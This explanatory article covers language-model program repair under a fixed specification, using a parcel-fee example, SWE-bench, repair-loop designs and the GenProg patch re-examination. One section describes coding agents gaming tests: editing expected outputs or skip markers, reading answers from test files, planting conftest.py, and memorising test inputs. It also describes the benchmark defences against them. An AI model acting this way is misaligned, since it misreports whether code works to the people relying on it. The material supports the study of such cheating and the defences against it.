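# Can language models repair failing code from test feedback while the specification stays fixed?

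## What repair under a frozen specification means

Automated program repair is the study of how to fix faulty programs without a programmer writing the fix. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) calls the most widely studied form test suite based repair. In this form, a tool receives a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails, and searches for a code change that makes all of them pass. Early tools such as GenProg searched by random variation and selection. Newer ones use a large language model, a system trained on text and code that can write a program from a description. The model reads the failure and proposes a change, the tool rebuilds the program and reruns the tests, and this build-test-patch loop repeats until the tests pass or the budget runs out.

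A failing test means that the program does not match its specification, the statement of what the code must do. Changing either one can remove the mismatch, but when the specification is frozen, the repair process can only read it and must change the program instead. File permissions can enforce only part of this rule, and explaining why requires defining some terms.

### Specification, test, oracle, patch

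A specification states what a program must do. It may be a paragraph of prose, an interface (the names, inputs and outputs that other code relies on), a set of tests or a set of logical formulas. A test runs the program on a chosen input and checks the result. Software engineers use the word "oracle" for whatever determines the right result. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual oracles in repair work: an assertion already in the test suite, a newly written test of the requirement, a reference program, or a human reviewer. Some oracles are very weak. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) reports acceptance tests that checked only whether the program finished with exit code 0, the conventional signal for "no error", and did not check its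 output.

A patch is a proposed change to the code. Let the test suite be n pairs of an input x_i and an expected output y_i, and let D be the set of permitted inputs. A patch is plausible if the patched program P passes every test, meaning P(x_i) = y_i for all n pairs. It is correct if P(x) is what the specification requires for every x in D. Running the n tests is enough to check plausibility, but D usually contains too many inputs to check correctness the same way.

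Formal definitions of the repair task tend to require only plausibility, meaning that the repaired program passes the tests. *InspectCoder* (2025), which pairs a language model with a debugger, gives the model a requirement, a buggy program and a failing test. It defines success as a program that passes all the test cases, whether or not the program meets the requirement.

### A parcel fee and three ways to make its tests pass

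Suppose a carrier charges 5 for a parcel of up to 2 kg, plus 1 for each started kilogram above 2, for any weight w greater than 0. A parcel of 2.2 kg has started its third kilogram, so it costs 6. The carrier's code computes

`fee(w) = 5 + max(0, floor(w - 2))`

where floor rounds down to a whole number. Four tests come with it: fee(1) = 5, fee(2) = 5, fee(3) = 6 and fee(2.5) = 6. The last one fails, because floor(0.5) is 0 and the code returns 5.

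One correct repair replaces floor with ceil, which rounds up. The patched code passes all four tests and would pass any other test that follows the tariff, because charging for each started kilogram means rounding up.

Another repair computes `5 + max(0, round(w - 2 + 0.01))`, where round goes to the nearest whole number. It also passes all four tests. The 0.01 is needed for the test that originally failed, a 2.5 kg parcel. Some languages, including Python, round an exact half to the nearest even number, so round(0.5) would give 0, while round(0.51) gives 1. At 2.2 kg the code computes round(0.21), which is 0, and charges 5 instead of 6. It undercharges in the same way for nearly the first half of every kilogram above 2.

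One can also leave the code alone and change the expected value in the last test from 6 to 5. The suite then passes, but the code is as faulty as before. The tests are the only form of the specification that the loop executes, so this edit changes the specification, and correct code would now fail.

| Weight (kg) | Fee under the tariff | Faulty code | ceil patch | round patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
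| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2.5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 2.2 (no test) | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The round patch overfits: it passes the tests used during repair but fails the behaviour that those tests were meant to sample. Yu and colleagues distinguish two problems with such patches. In incomplete fixing, the patch corrects only some of the inputs the code got wrong. The round patch is a pure case, because the original code was wrong at every fractional weight above 2 kg and the patch corrects only the upper part of each kilogram. The worst case is a patch that corrects only the single input in the failing test, here a line that returns 6 if w equals 2.5. In regression introduction, the patch breaks inputs that used to work. For example, a patch that charges a flat 6 for everything above 2 kg passes all four tests but returns 6 for a 4 kg parcel, for which the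 faulty code correctly returned 7.

### Why a test suite is only a sample

Adding the test fee(2.2) = 6 rejects the round patch, but raising the nudge from 0.01 to 0.4 gives a program that passes all five tests and still fails at 2.05 kg. The same problem arises with any finite list of weights, even if the fees are worked out correctly from the tariff. Let f be the smallest fraction by which any listed weight above 2 kg exceeds a whole number. Any nudge above 0.5 − f and below 0.5 passes every test on the list but undercharges a parcel that is slightly enough over a whole kilogram. If the carrier weighed in whole grams and refused anything over 30 kg, 30,000 tests would cover every case, but real programs seldom have so small an input space.

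More tests help only if their oracle is right. Wu and colleagues point out that, for a fixed set of candidate patches, extra tests can only shrink the set that passes or leave it unchanged, and that whether the newly rejected patches are faulty depends on the expected values in the new tests. Tools that generate tests automatically often take the program's current behaviour as the oracle. Such a tool, run on the faulty parcel code, might pick 2.2 kg and record 5 as the expected fee, so the round patch would pass and the correct patch would fail.

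Yu and colleagues studied this problem on 224 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real faults in Java programs. They gave generated tests to a repair tool called Nopol, one at a time, and discarded any test that left the tool unable to find a patch, reasoning that such a test probably recorded the bug. The remaining tests reduced regressions for 16 of 19 bugs but did very little for incomplete fixing. This is roughly what one would expect, since behaviour recorded from a faulty program can help preserve what already worked but is a poor guide to how the faulty parts should behave.

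Since a complete oracle is rarely available, researchers use substitutes for correctness, and their definitions of it vary. In *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017), a correct patch is one that "fixes and only fixes the bug". *Smart Contract Repair* (2019) leaves the decision to manual analysis. *ComPass* (2026) requires a plausible patch to be semantically equivalent to the developer's intended fix, meaning that the two programs behave identically on every permitted input. It is sensible to compare behaviour rather than wording, since Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed in their code from the developer's version.

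Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, call a patch "correct" if it passes the relevant tests, which most of the literature calls "plausible". No general procedure can decide whether two programs are semantically equivalent, so they settle for equivalence "modulo tests", where two patches are equivalent if they pass and fail the same tests. The ceil patch and the round patch are equivalent by this definition. A reported rate of "correct" repairs therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition of "correct" the paper uses.

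### Three ways to lose a specification

The bluntest way to weaken a specification is to edit its text. Adding "for whole-number weights" to the tariff would make the faulty parcel code correct, because rounding up and rounding down give the same result for whole numbers. *AuXSpec* (2026), a system that turns programming problems into formal specifications, has a rule against this. Under its instructions for repairing a broken specification, limiting inputs to a bound absent from the problem counts as weakening the meaning. If the only repair that compiles would weaken the meaning, the model doing the repair must return the section unchanged and mark it as having no faithful repair. *AuXSpec* has to rely on this rule because it can't lock a specification that it needs to edit.

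Rewriting a specification seems reasonable when its wording is at fault. *From Failing to Passing* (2026) notes that a test may fail because the description led the model to a reading the developer never intended, so it tries changing the description as well as the code. A loop with a frozen specification can't do this. But success after rewording doesn't show that a model can repair code while the specification stays fixed, because the program that passes may still violate the original text.

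A specification can also be lost when someone edits the tests or the code that runs them, for example by changing the expected fee from 6 to 5. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) catalogues the shortcuts taken by coding agents, which are language models that can open files, edit them and run commands by themselves. It calls this kind of edit test-oracle tampering, and its definition covers changes to assertions, expected outputs, skip markers, and the stored data and reference files that tests read. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of cheating, deliberately lets the agent edit the problem statement, the solution file, the test cases and the script that runs them.

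Finally, the specification and the tests can stay unchanged while the code fits only the visible cases. *The Verification Horizon* lists this separately as visible-test overfitting, and says it typically shows up as code that branches on sample inputs, expected strings or the names of test files. *SpecBench* (2026) reports an extreme case, a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a lookup table of memorised test inputs. The round patch also belongs here, though it need not involve cheating, since a programmer who thought that the carrier rounds to the nearest kilogram could write something close to it in good faith.

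Making files read-only prevents edits to the specification and tests, provided the lock also covers the test script, its data and its configuration. It does not prevent fitted code, which changes no protected file. In *EvilGenie*, a submitted solution can open the file of test cases and read the answers from it.

The standard defence is to hold back some tests. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) borrowed this idea from machine learning, using one test suite to guide the repair and an independent suite to evaluate the finished patch. A patch that passes the first suite but fails part of the second has overfitted. The programs in the study came from a beginners' programming course, where students learned how many tests their submission passed but never saw the tests. Smith and colleagues still classed those tests as ones that could guide development, which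 was right because even a pass count is information. A test is therefore visible if its content or results influence the repair, and held out if it is not used until the patch is final.

*EvilGenie* holds back a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. In *SpecBench*, the visible tests exercise features one at a time, while the held-out tests combine the same features as a real user would. *SpecBench* uses the gap between the two pass rates to measure how far a program has drifted from the specification.

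### The SWE-bench task format

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws 2,294 repair tasks from about 93,000 pull requests, which are developers' proposed changes, in 12 open-source Python projects. Much of the later evidence on language models uses its format. Each task comes from a pull request that the project accepted, that resolved an issue (a bug report or a feature request), and that changed the project's test files. Jimenez and colleagues used the changes to the code as the reference solution and the changes to the tests as a hidden test patch. They ran the tests before and after applying the reference solution and kept only the tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

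The solver receives a snapshot of the repository as it stood before the developer's change, together with the text of the issue, which averages 195 words. It returns a patch. The grading program resets the repository to the snapshot, installs it, applies the hidden test patch and then the solver's patch, and runs the tests. Two lists decide the result:

- Fail-to-pass tests failed before the reference solution and passed after it. They check that the patch resolves the issue.
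- Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after. They check that the patch has not broken anything else.

The task counts as resolved only if every test on both lists passes, and a missing test counts as a failure. A partial fix, a fix that causes a regression and a failure to produce any valid patch all receive the same failing score (*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, 2026).

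The parcel example fits this format. The issue would be a customer's complaint that a 2.5 kg parcel cost 5 instead of 6, the fail-to-pass test would be fee(2.5) = 6, and the other three tests would be pass-to-pass. The round patch would count as resolving the issue. This is a reasonable comparison, because the median SWE-bench task has 51 pass-to-pass tests and one fail-to-pass test. The format guards fairly well against regressions in the code its tests cover, but it often checks the new behaviour with only one example.

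SWE-bench also differs from the parcel case in its specification, which is the text of an issue. The solver cannot change that text, but a bug report seldom states everything the code must do. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a hidden test that requires an exact warning message found nowhere in the issue.

The format itself also supplies no test feedback, because the solver sees neither list of tests. The pass-to-pass tests come from the repository's existing suite, as the research group Epoch AI notes, so an agent that can run commands may be able to run many of them without knowing which ones count. The developer added the fail-to-pass tests with the fix, so the agent can check the disputed behaviour only with tests it writes itself.

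### Three questions in one

Whether language models can repair failing code from test feedback under a frozen specification involves three questions. The first is whether the tests pass after the model's changes, which can be determined by running them if the test harness is sound.

A repair loop may succeed only because the model gets several attempts, not because it sees feedback. A model that writes floor on its first attempt might well write ceil on its second without seeing any test result. To credit the feedback, an experimenter has to compare the loop with blind resampling, in which the model gets a similar budget to write fresh solutions to the original task without seeing the failed attempt or the test results. A SWE-bench score alone does not provide this comparison.

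The visible tests have already been used, so evidence that the repaired program meets the specification must come from somewhere else, such as held-out tests, a comparison with a reference program, or a proof. A repair can respond to feedback and pass every visible test but still violate the specification. In the round patch, the 0.01 serves only to satisfy the failing test at 2.5 kg, so the feedback clearly shaped the repair. All four tests pass, but the carrier still loses money on every 2.2 kg parcel.

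## How a build-test-patch loop works

A build-test-patch loop needs a controller, an ordinary program that copies files, starts builds, runs tests and decides whether to go on. The controller calls the language model when it needs a patch. Published systems differ in detail, but most come close to this outline:

```
lock and hash the specification, the tests and the test scripts
results = build and test a clean copy of the faulty code
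history = []
while budget remains:
    bundle = evidence(classify(results), history)
    patch  = ask_model(specification, code, bundle)
    restore the clean copy
    if patch is malformed, does not apply or touches a locked file:
        results = reason for rejection
    else:
        apply patch and build
        results = build errors, or the result of every test
    if every test passed and the hashes still match:
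        stop and send the patch to final grading
    add (patch, results) to history
stop and report that no repair was found
```

Each attempt starts from a clean copy so that leftovers from failed attempts don't obscure which edit changed the result. *CONTRAFIX* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for repairing security vulnerabilities that restores the original files after every round and carries the failed patch forward only as text, together with its error messages. *EvidenT* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for repairing Linux software packages that no longer build, which instead keeps the edits from earlier rounds. In these packages, fixing one error often just lets the build run far enough to reach the next.

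### Classifying the failure

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRACREPAIR*, present a repair system for Java that sorts every failed patch into one of four outcomes. The parcel code can illustrate each of them:

- Compilation failure: the patched program does not build. A misspelled function name has this effect in Java.
- Runtime failure: the program builds, but a test ends in an exception or runs out of time. Python code that calls ceil without importing it fails this way, because Python looks up the name only when it reaches the line.
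- Remaining failure: the test that failed originally still fails. In Python, the round patch without its 0.01, `5 + max(0, round(w - 2))`, still charges 5 for a 2.5 kg parcel.
- Regression failure: the original test now passes, but a test that used to pass fails. `5 + ceil(w - 2)` charges the correct 6 for 2.5 kg but only 4 for a 1 kg parcel, because it has lost the `max(0, …)`.

The result of each build and test run guides the next attempt. If the patch doesn't compile, the idea behind it may still be right. If it compiles but the original test still fails, there is more reason to doubt the diagnosis. If a test that used to pass now fails, that suggests the patch needs a narrower condition.

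### What the evidence bundle contains

The evidence bundle is the information about the failure that the controller gives the model. A small bundle contains the name of the failing test, the expected and observed values, and the stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress when the failure occurred. For the parcel code, the main part would be "fee(2.5): expected 6, got 5". This gives the size and direction of the error but not its cause.

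Stack traces help locate the fault. *EVIACT* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) matches the names and line numbers in the failure output against an index of the code and selects three suspect passages for the model to work on. It searches again if patches to those passages keep failing. In 45% of the 200 failed runs that the team examined by hand, the code that needed fixing was never among the suspects. Sometimes the trace pointed to where the failure appeared, while the fault lay elsewhere.

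An execution trace is more detailed and records which statements ran, which way each branch went and what values the variables held. For the parcel code, it would show that w - 2 is 0.5 and that the floor of 0.5 is 0, which comes close to identifying the bug. PracRepair records a trace of the faulty function and another after each failed patch, then reports where the two differ.

Cheng and colleagues give the example of a function in a Java compression library that should write eight bits at a time but wrote seven. The model's first patch changed the condition for writing out a byte inside a loop. The original error disappeared, but a different one appeared. Comparing the traces showed that a final write after the loop did not match the new condition, and the next patch corrected that write too.

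Tests of PracRepair with parts removed show how much each part adds. The tests used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on 391 Defects4J bugs. Prompting the model directly correctly repaired 84 bugs. A loop with validation feedback repaired 105, and adding a step in which the model writes and answers its own diagnostic questions raised this to 115. The full system, which can also look up related code and traces, repaired 139, compared with 120 without the traces.

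With GPT-4o, PracRepair correctly repaired 333 of 829 Defects4J bugs. ReInFix, the strongest earlier system, repaired 291 with the same model. PracRepair found a plausible patch for another 80 bugs but no correct one. Cheng and colleagues took the ReInFix figures from its own paper, and the main comparison gives the systems the exact faulty lines. Without those lines, PracRepair with GPT-3.5 fell from 139 correct repairs to 105 on a set of 391 bugs.

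A nearby input that passes can be as informative as the one that fails. ContraFix makes small changes to a crashing input until it has one version that triggers the same fault and another that runs safely through the same code. It then compares the values of variables at points both runs reach. In one interpreter bug, a call with 62 arguments fitted in the allocated memory, while a call with 63 reached the end of it. This difference pointed to a missing check for free space.

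With GPT-5-mini, ContraFix produced patches that passed the benchmark's checks for 92.0% of 200 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, 42 percentage points more than the earlier system AgenticRepair with the same model. But when Liu and colleagues audited the passing patches, they judged only 58.2% semantically correct. The figure for the strongest baseline was 31.3%, so better evidence seems to have improved correctness.

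### Build logs and repair history

Build logs contain far too much text, so EvidenT condenses them. It first strips repeated entries and shortens file paths. It then extracts the text around phrases such as "fatal error", records each piece's build stage, and uses a language model to discard pieces that contain no explicit error. When Zhao and colleagues disabled this condensation, the share of packages repaired fell from 53.9% to 29.7%, the largest drop from removing any single component.

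A build may also produce no usable log. EvidenT counts an attempt as failed if the build hasn't finished after 600 seconds, which is a fairly tight limit since the average build took 519 seconds. The next bundle records the timeout and the last status the build service showed. The limit keeps the controller from waiting forever, but the bundle doesn't show whether the patch caused an endless loop or the server was slow.

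EvidenT keeps only the latest build log but preserves the history of edits, and it turns failed edits into "do-not-repeat" rules tied to a file and a type of change. With GPT-5-mini and up to three iterations, it repaired 118 of 219 packages for the RISC-V processor architecture. The best earlier system, which Zhao and colleagues adapted to the task, repaired 45. With the same tools but its evidence cleared after each iteration, EvidenT repaired 42.

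These figures are weak evidence about repair under a fixed specification. EvidenT is allowed to edit the "spec file", a packaging recipe that lists dependencies and build commands and includes the stage that runs the package's tests. A repair counts as successful if the package builds, so an edit that skipped the tests could count too. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a successful build does not guarantee working software.

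### The scorecard

A scorecard lists the result of each test before and after a patch. Suppose the model first forgets the `max(0, …)` in the parcel code and then restores it:

| Test | Original code | Attempt 1: `5 + ceil(w - 2)` | Attempt 2: `5 + max(0, ceil(w - 2))` |
|---|---|---|---|
| fee(1) = 5 | pass | fail, got 4 | pass |
| fee(2) = 5 | pass | pass | pass |
| fee(3) = 6 | pass | pass | pass |
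| fee(2.5) = 6 | fail, got 5 | pass | pass |

The scorecard shows that attempt 1 repaired the target but broke the fee for light parcels. It passes three of four tests, as the original code did, so the pass count alone doesn't reveal the repair. A controller that receives only that count might discard a patch that needs one small correction.

The model can also fit the code to any expected value on the scorecard, so held-out tests have to stay off it.

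### Checking a patch before testing it

Running a full test suite on a patch that doesn't even compile wastes time. EviACT puts a compile gate in front of the tests. For a patch p and the original code s₀, the gate is

`g_CMP(p) = I_DIFF(p) · I_APPLY(p) · I_COMP(s₀ ⊕ p)`

I_DIFF is 1 if the patch is well formed, I_APPLY is 1 if it applies cleanly, and I_COMP is 1 if the patched code, written s₀ ⊕ p, passes the syntax or build checks. Each is 0 otherwise. If any of them is 0, the product is 0, and the controller returns the error to the model without running any tests.

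If the patch gets through, EviACT runs the tests that reproduce the bug and, only if those pass, the full regression suite:

`g_TD(p) = I_GREEN(s₀ ⊕ p) · I_REG(s₀ ⊕ p)`

I_GREEN is 1 if the target tests pass, and I_REG is 1 if the regression suite passes. SWE-bench hides the real fail-to-pass tests, so a language model writes the target tests from the issue text. A misreading of the issue can therefore end up in both the tests and the patch.

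Meng and colleagues compared EviACT with mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent that decides for itself when to run tests. Both used the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with the same limits on time and tool calls:

| Task set | EviACT | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks checked by people | 75.6% | 65.6% |
| SWE-bench Lite, 300 tasks with small fixes | 81.0% | 66.3% |
| SWE-bench Live, a sample of 100 recent tasks | 44.0% | 25.0% |

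With a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, EviACT resolved 82.6%, 95.7% and 53.0%. How to interpret its lead over mini-SWE-agent depends partly on whether the regression suite inside the loop includes the benchmark's hidden tests. If it does, EviACT can keep trying until they pass.

A second experiment avoids this doubt by using an advisory version of EviACT, in which the controller ran every check and showed the model the results but never blocked the next step. This version resolved 72.7% of the Lite tasks, compared with 81.0% when the checks were binding. Since both versions produced the same kinds of evidence, the 8.3-point difference comes from forcing the process to act on that evidence. Binding checks still let some overfitted patches through. Of 100 accepted patches that Meng and colleagues inspected, 78 were correct, 12 overfitted the tests and 10 could not be classified.

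### Keeping the specification fixed

During repair, EviACT protects its tests by instructing the model in the prompt not to modify, skip, delete or disable them. A model can fail to follow this instruction, so benchmark designers add measures that work even if it does.

| Measure | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only or restored test files | Grading uses the original versions of those files | New files that the test runner loads by itself |
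| List of editable paths | An accepted patch changes no file outside the list | What the permitted code does when it runs |
| Recorded hashes | A change to a listed file does not go unnoticed | Files that nobody listed |
| Fresh container for grading | Nothing but the patch leaves the agent's workspace | Anything inside the patch |
| Tests withheld during repair | The model cannot read them or fit code to them | Whether the tests match the specification |

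*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) describes a grading program that waits for the agent to exit, restores every file that the hidden tests will change, and deletes anything the agent has put where a new test file belongs. It then checks that the test runner can find the tests. If the runner finds none, the attempt fails, because some test runners report success when they have nothing to run.

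A newly created file can still remain after the restoration. For example, Python's pytest automatically loads any file named conftest.py in the test directories, and such a file can change how tests run. A list of editable paths would catch the file if the controller sees every edit. When the benchmark *sudo L7* (2026) collects the agent's changes, it ignores the repository's own settings for the version-control program git because those settings could hide a file.

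A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents. In practice, any edit to the file changes its hash, so the controller can record the hashes before the loop and compare them afterwards. This detects tampering but does not prevent it. *sudo L7* applies this check to the grading program. It also takes the grade directly from that program's output, because an agent could alter a results file.

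*BeyondSWE* (2026), another benchmark for coding agents, extracts the patch and applies it in a fresh container, an isolated environment the agent hasn't used, so cached files and altered settings don't carry over. It also removes the later project history, where an agent could look up the developer's fix. *CraftBench-UE* (2026), which tests agents on projects for the Unreal game engine, replaces the bodies of its tests with empty stubs while the agent works, so the project still compiles but the agent can't read the tests. These measures don't help if the tests are poor. The full patch from the parcel example, `5 + max(0, round(w - 2 + 0.01))`, would still be accepted because it passes all four tests.

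### Stopping rules, budgets and flaky tests

Most loops stop at the first plausible patch or when they reach a limit on rounds, time or computation. EviACT allows 45 minutes or 56 tool calls per task, with 36 calls for finding the code and 20 for patching it. *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs* (2026), a comparison of programming tools, allows ten corrective rounds and then records that the process did not converge.

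PracRepair allows three refinement rounds in each of up to three independent sessions. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, it repaired 89 bugs with no refinement, then 107, 119 and 139 with one, two and three rounds, and further rounds added nothing. EvidenT repaired 63 packages with one iteration, 95 with two and 118 with three, so its limit of three may have prevented some repairs. Each round is also another attempt, so these counts don't show how much of the gain came from feedback rather than from trying again.

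All these rules assume that a test result depends only on the code. But a flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on identical code, perhaps because it checks a web page before the data has loaded. Suppose a correct patch must pass 51 tests, the median number of pass-to-pass tests in SWE-bench, and each test independently fails wrongly 1% of the time. The chance that all of them pass is 0.99⁵¹, or about 60%, so the controller would reject the correct patch about four times in ten.

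A false failure enters the evidence bundle, and the model tries to repair code that is not broken. In a system with do-not-repeat rules, the false failure could also rule out the correct patch for the rest of the run.

Flaky tests can also let bad patches through. Suppose the only test that exposes a fault passes by chance one time in ten. The loop stops at the first pass, so if the model can submit up to ten equally faulty patches, the chance that one is accepted is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

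The obvious precaution is to run the tests several times on the original code before the loop begins and set aside any whose results vary. Dropping an inconvenient test later is risky because it changes the specification that the loop enforces. It is better to rerun the whole suite on the final patch than to rerun only the failures, which gives faulty patches extra chances to pass.

### Two larger projects

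Some developers use such loops for much larger jobs than fixing a bug. *app.build* (Kniazev, Kravchenko and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that generates web applications from a short description. The system builds the database structure, the server code and the user interface in turn, checking and repairing each part before moving on. Of the paper's 300 runs, 120 used Claude Sonnet 4, with 30 for the full system and 30 for each of three versions that lacked one kind of check. The other 180 used two open-weight models with simpler checks.

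| Version | Passed automated checks | Viable according to human testers | Mean quality, 0 to 10 | Cost of 30 apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All checks | 86.7% | 22 of 30 | 8.06 | $110.20 |
| No unit tests of server code | 93.3% | 24 of 30 | 7.78 | $71.05 |
| No linter | 93.3% | 24 of 30 | 8.25 | $70.49 |
| No browser tests | 83.3% | 27 of 30 | 8.62 | $86.17 |

A viable app had to start and roughly match its description. Without unit tests, two more apps were viable, but the share with working view and edit functions fell from 90% to 60%. The linter, which flags suspicious code without running it, had mixed effects. According to the human testers, removing the browser tests helped most. Kniazev and colleagues found that these tests often rejected working apps because they required particular page elements or checked the page before its data had loaded.

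With 30 apps per version, a difference of two could easily be chance, and even the five extra viable apps produced without browser tests are not conclusive. The individual failures are more persuasive evidence because they show how a bad test can make a repair loop try to fix the wrong thing.

Weak tests were also a problem. With GPT-OSS-120B, one of the open-weight models, 43.3% of apps started, but only 30.0% also matched the request. Many of the apps that started were placeholder pages marked "Under Construction".

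According to Neon, the database company that launched app.build, the system generates unit tests and browser tests along with the application, so the tests in this study were not a fixed specification. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, reports a similar arrangement at OpenAI, where the coding agent Codex wrote a whole product, including its tests and the configuration that runs them. When the same system writes both the program and its tests, the program can pass because both reflect the same misunderstanding.

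In *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, Abenhaïm (2026) froze a specification for a change to an existing program, a coding assistant with 717,725 lines of code. The program relied throughout on a panel staying open while an AI request ran. The change would let users close the panel and later return to the same running request. No existing test covered this behaviour.

An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a specification, which grew to 55 pages, and checked it against the source code in 14 passes, making about 85 corrections. Abenhaïm then froze the specification. The agent wrote the code, fixed the build and test errors in a separate session, and compared the code with the specification in 17 more passes, making 116 corrections. The correction counts include estimates of five for each of five early passes whose records Abenhaïm had lost. The change touched 189 files,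 took three days and cost USD 2,430.

The older test suite showed no regressions afterwards, and Abenhaïm saw no bugs in about thirty sessions of use. This is one project, reported by the person whose company distributes the tool. It shows that an agent can complete a change of this size and produce working software, but without a control, it doesn't show whether the long series of checks was necessary.

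The agent made most of the corrections by reading its own code and changing it where it decided the code departed from the specification, rather than by responding to test feedback. In an online discussion of *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, Abenhaïm confirmed that the agent did all of this evaluation itself, in separate sessions to reduce bias. When asked, Abenhaïm also acknowledged not knowing whether the agent had chosen correctly where the original request left a choice open.

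The process ended after two consecutive passes with no findings. The earlier counts give some reason to doubt this stopping rule. Passes 10 to 14 produced only three or four corrections each, which suggested the work was nearly done, but pass 15 produced ten.

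## GenProg and the re-examination of its patches

The build-test-patch loop is older than language models. *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) introduced the method behind GenProg, which repairs existing C programs and needs only tests to define what a program should do. Le Goues (2013), one of GenProg's developers, wrote in a doctoral dissertation that general automated repair was "unheard of in 2009" but had multi-paper sessions at the leading conferences by 2013. In 2015, other researchers reran GenProg's published patches and found that most did not pass the tests they had supposedly passed.

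### How GenProg searches for a patch

GenProg takes a faulty program, a test that fails and several tests that pass. It makes a population of randomly edited copies of the program, called variants, scores each by running the tests, and builds the next generation from those that score well. *GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) used a population of 40 variants and up to ten generations. If that failed, the search restarted once with different settings.

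Random edits to a whole program would rarely hit the fault, so GenProg first estimates which code is responsible for the failure, a step called fault localization. It records the statements that each test executes and gives each statement a weight. The higher the weight, the more likely GenProg is to edit the statement. A statement that only the failing test executes gets a weight of 1, and one that a passing test also executes typically gets 0.01. A statement that the failing test never reaches gets 0, so GenProg does not edit it.

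One of the test programs was nullhttpd, a small web server. A POST request sends data to a server along with the data's length, and nullhttpd did not check that length. An attacker could send a negative length to overflow the server's memory and take control of the server. If the failing test is such an attack and the passing test fetches an ordinary page, GenProg puts nearly all the weight on the code that handles POST requests.

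An edit deletes the chosen statement, inserts a copy of another statement after it, or swaps the two, with equal probability. The other statement can come from anywhere in the same program, but GenProg never writes a new statement or changes part of one. Le Goues and colleagues reasoned that a program with a mistake in one place often handles a similar situation correctly elsewhere. In nullhttpd, another function did check the length, and the repair sent POST data through that function. GenProg also joins the first part of one variant to the second part of another, which is called crossover.

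The score of a variant P is its fitness:

`fitness(P) = W_pos × (passing tests that P still passes) + W_neg × (failing tests that P now passes)`

Le Goues and colleagues set W_pos to 1 and W_neg to 10, and a variant that does not compile scores 0. The parcel code can illustrate the scoring, though GenProg could not make all of these edits itself. Three of its tests pass at the start and one fails:

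| Variant | Passing tests kept | Failing test | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 3 | still fails | 3 × 1 + 0 × 10 = 3 |
| Always return 6 | 1 | passes | 1 × 1 + 1 × 10 = 11 |
| `5 + ceil(w - 2)` | 2 | passes | 2 × 1 + 1 × 10 = 12 |
| round patch | 3 | passes | 3 × 1 + 1 × 10 = 13 |
| ceil patch | 3 | passes | 3 × 1 + 1 × 10 = 13 |

Weighting the failing test heavily avoids the problem with plain pass counts. `5 + ceil(w - 2)` scores 12 instead of 3, so it has a good chance of surviving into the next generation. The weights don't distinguish the round patch from the correct one, because both score 13, and the search stops at whichever it finds first.

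The variant that passes all the tests has usually collected at least ten times as many changes as it needs. GenProg removes the surplus by delta debugging, a method that drops changes and reruns the tests until removing any single remaining change would make a test fail. The final patches averaged 5.1 lines, short enough for a person to read, but minimisation also removes any change whose effect no test can detect.

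### 55 of 105 bugs for $403

In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues (2012) set out to measure what share of real bugs GenProg could repair, and at what cost. They searched the histories of eight open-source C programs, 5.1 million lines in all, for changes that made a program pass tests it had previously failed, and found 105 bugs. For each bug, the tests that only the later version passed became the failing tests, and those that both versions passed became the passing tests. SWE-bench later sorted its tests in much the same way.

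For this study, GenProg saved a lot of memory by storing each variant as a list of edits instead of a whole program. It replaced the swap with an edit that overwrites one statement with another, and it weighted failing tests only twice as much as passing ones. GenProg scored most variants on the failing tests and a random tenth of the passing tests, and ran the full suite only on the best variants. On the older benchmark programs, GenProg found a repair 68% more often with the new representation and edits.

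GenProg ran ten parallel searches for each bug on rented cloud machines, with each search lasting up to 12 hours. It reported repairs for 55 of the 105 bugs. The whole experiment cost $403, or $7.32 per repaired bug, including the cost of the failures. A successful repair took 96 minutes on average, including about an hour spent waiting for a cheap machine to become available.

Le Goues and colleagues called this "a very strong result". They compared two patches in detail with the developers' fixes but did not inspect all 318 distinct patches the searches produced.

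### Running the patches again

Qi and colleagues at MIT applied GenProg's published patches, rebuilt the programs and compared their outputs with the correct ones. They did the same for the related tools RSRepair, which searches at random, and AE, which searches in a fixed order. They judged whether a patch was plausible by the program's outputs, regardless of what the original test script had reported. The field's distinction between plausible and correct patches comes from this study.

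| Tool | Patches examined | Plausible | Equivalent to one deletion | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 104 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 37 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 22 | 3 |

Qi and colleagues found that, of the 55 bugs GenProg was reported to have repaired, only 18 had a plausible patch and 2 had a correct one. For each incorrect patch, they supplied a test that exposed its fault, so readers could check the verdict by running the program.

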